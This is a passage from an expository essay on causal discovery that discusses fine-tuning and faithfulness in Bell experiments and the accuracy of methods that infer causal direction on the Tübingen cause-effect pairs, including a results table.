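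The obvious causal model has a hidden common cause λ of A and B and no influence between the laboratories. In that model, each particle in effect carries a predetermined outcome for each setting. If the outcomes agree for the first three combinations of settings, they must also agree for the fourth, where they are required to disagree. At most three of the four requirements can hold at once, so the average success rate is at most 75 per cent, a limit called a Bell inequality.

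In a Bell experiment, the measurement settings are independent of each other, and each outcome is independent of the distant setting given the local one, since otherwise experimenters could send messages between the laboratories faster than light. Wood and Spekkens prove that every classical causal model that reproduces these independences and violates a Bell inequality must be fine-tuned.

The proof rules out the possible links one by one. The independences imply that S is independent of B, and T of A. Without cancellation, no arrow or hidden common cause can connect S with B, T with A, or S with T. An arrow from A to B is also impossible, because S is connected with A and would then be dependent on B. The only remaining link between the laboratories is a hidden common cause of A and B, so the limit of 75 per cent applies again.

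A simple model with an influence faster than light illustrates the fine-tuning. Let λ be a fair coin and set A := λ. Let B be λ, flipped if both settings are 1, and flipped again in a random 15 per cent of runs. This gives the quantum probabilities to the nearest per cent, and B is 0 or 1 equally often whatever S is. But if λ were 1 in 60 per cent of runs, then with T = 1, B would equal 1 in 57 per cent of runs with S = 0 and 43 per cent with S = 1. The left laboratory could then send messages by changing its setting.

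Superdeterministic models, in which a hidden variable influences the choice of settings, need similar tuning. So do retrocausal models, in which a setting influences the past. *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling* (2025) accepts that retrocausal models need this tuning, and suggests that a deeper theory may not fit directed graphs.

Algorithmic independence is less strict than faithfulness here. The fair-coin model needs a frequency of exactly ½, which is as easy to describe as the switch position in Lemeire's hall-light example. The theorem therefore shows a conflict with faithfulness, but showing a conflict with algorithmic independence would take a further argument.

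Wood and Spekkens discuss two responses. The first is Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, which gives particles definite positions guided by a wave. In this version, the exact match results from equilibration, as it does with the thermostat, but systems slightly out of equilibrium could in principle send signals faster than light. The second response keeps the ban on fine-tuning and replaces the hidden variables and classical probabilities with quantum counterparts. Wood and Spekkens considered this project incomplete. *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (2026) reports that, in thought experiments where one observer measures another, such generalised causal explanations conflict with quantum theory if we also assume that observed events are absolute and choices are free.

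Some correlations that look quantum can be explained classically without fine-tuning. In *Spurious quantum correlations*, Khanna, Pusey and Colbeck (2026) study a graph with four observed variables and two hidden ones, in which quantum systems can produce correlations that classical hidden variables cannot. Adding one arrow gives a graph in which classical variables produce all these correlations faithfully, without any influence that relativity forbids. For some other graphs, including Bell's, no faithful classical explanation exists.

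Bell correlations are thus a counterexample to the claim that classical causal models are adequate without fine-tuning. They do not show whether to give up classical causal models or the assumption of no fine-tuning. They also provide little evidence about altitude and temperature, or about most other systems to which people apply causal discovery, where entanglement plays no apparent role.

### Accuracy on real pairs

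If exceptional systems are rare, methods that rely on genericity should usually find the right causal direction in real data. The standard test is a collection called the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij et al., 2016) describes 100 pairs from 37 datasets, in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics, and uses background knowledge to justify the causal direction of each pair. One of the best methods, based on additive noise, was right for 63 ± 10 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

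More flexible models have not clearly improved on this. Xi and colleagues tested their velocity models on the same collection, whose first pair is altitude and temperature. The table shows the percentage of correct directions. For each velocity model, it reports the result from the density estimator that did best on that dataset. SIM and SIM-G are simulated benchmarks that Mooij and colleagues published with the real pairs.

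| Model | Simulated, additive noise | Simulated, location-scale noise | SIM | SIM-G | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise velocity | 87 | 95 | 67 | 82 | 64 |
| Linear velocity | 70 | 67 | 58 | 74 | 69 |
| Quadratic velocity | 92 | 95 | 63 | 96 | 59 |
| Location-scale (Immer and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 79 | 81 | 60 |

Accuracy on the real pairs ranged from 38 to 69 per cent across all of Xi and colleagues' combinations of velocity model and density estimator, with most results between 40 and 60. The 69 per cent figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

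A method can fail on a real pair because the true mechanism lies outside its model class. Both directions then fit badly, and the method selects whichever fits less badly. It can also fail because the system is fine-tuned, in which case the true model is in the class but a reversed model fits equally well. Both problems push accuracy towards 50 per cent, though a wrong class can push it lower, and a table of accuracies is not enough to distinguish them.

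Estimation error adds to the difficulty. On one simulated location-scale benchmark, changing only the method of estimating the density's derivatives reduced the linear velocity model's accuracy from 77 per cent to 8 per cent.

The SIM results suggest that a wrong model class is enough to explain poor accuracy. The SIM mechanisms are random functions that take the noise as an additional input, so they are not tuned to their causes, yet the velocity models reached at most 67 per cent accuracy. Dhir and colleagues' higher score on real pairs, obtained with a very flexible prior, also supports this explanation. Neither result rules out fine-tuning in some of the real pairs.

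Simulations have the advantage that we know which assumption fails. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 algorithms on more than 2,400 synthetic datasets with 10 to 50 variables. It violates eight assumptions separately, including faithfulness, the absence of hidden common causes, and the form of the mechanisms. Differentiable methods, which search for a graph by continuous optimisation, were robust in the commonly used scenarios except when all variables were rescaled to the same variance.

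That exception makes the good results less reassuring, because the baseline simulations gave every noise the same variance. Effects therefore tended to vary more than their causes, and rescaling removes this clue. Real mechanisms seldom have equal noise variances, and units of measurement are arbitrary. The unfaithful scenario also provides little evidence about the exceptions in two-variable models, because 10 of the 12 algorithms do not assume faithfulness. Those exceptions involve other matches, such as a normal cause with a linear mechanism.

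Testing the fit in each direction separately, as Prakash and colleagues do, would distinguish the explanations better than counting correct answers, because only a wrong model class should make the fit fail in both directions. Xi and colleagues propose using their measure of fit this way, but only when the density estimates are good.

Data from a second environment would help when both causal directions fit the data. If the distribution of the cause changes while the mechanism stays the same, an accidental match between them should disappear, and one direction should begin to fit worse. A persistent match would suggest a regulator, a common design or some other process that keeps the two matched.
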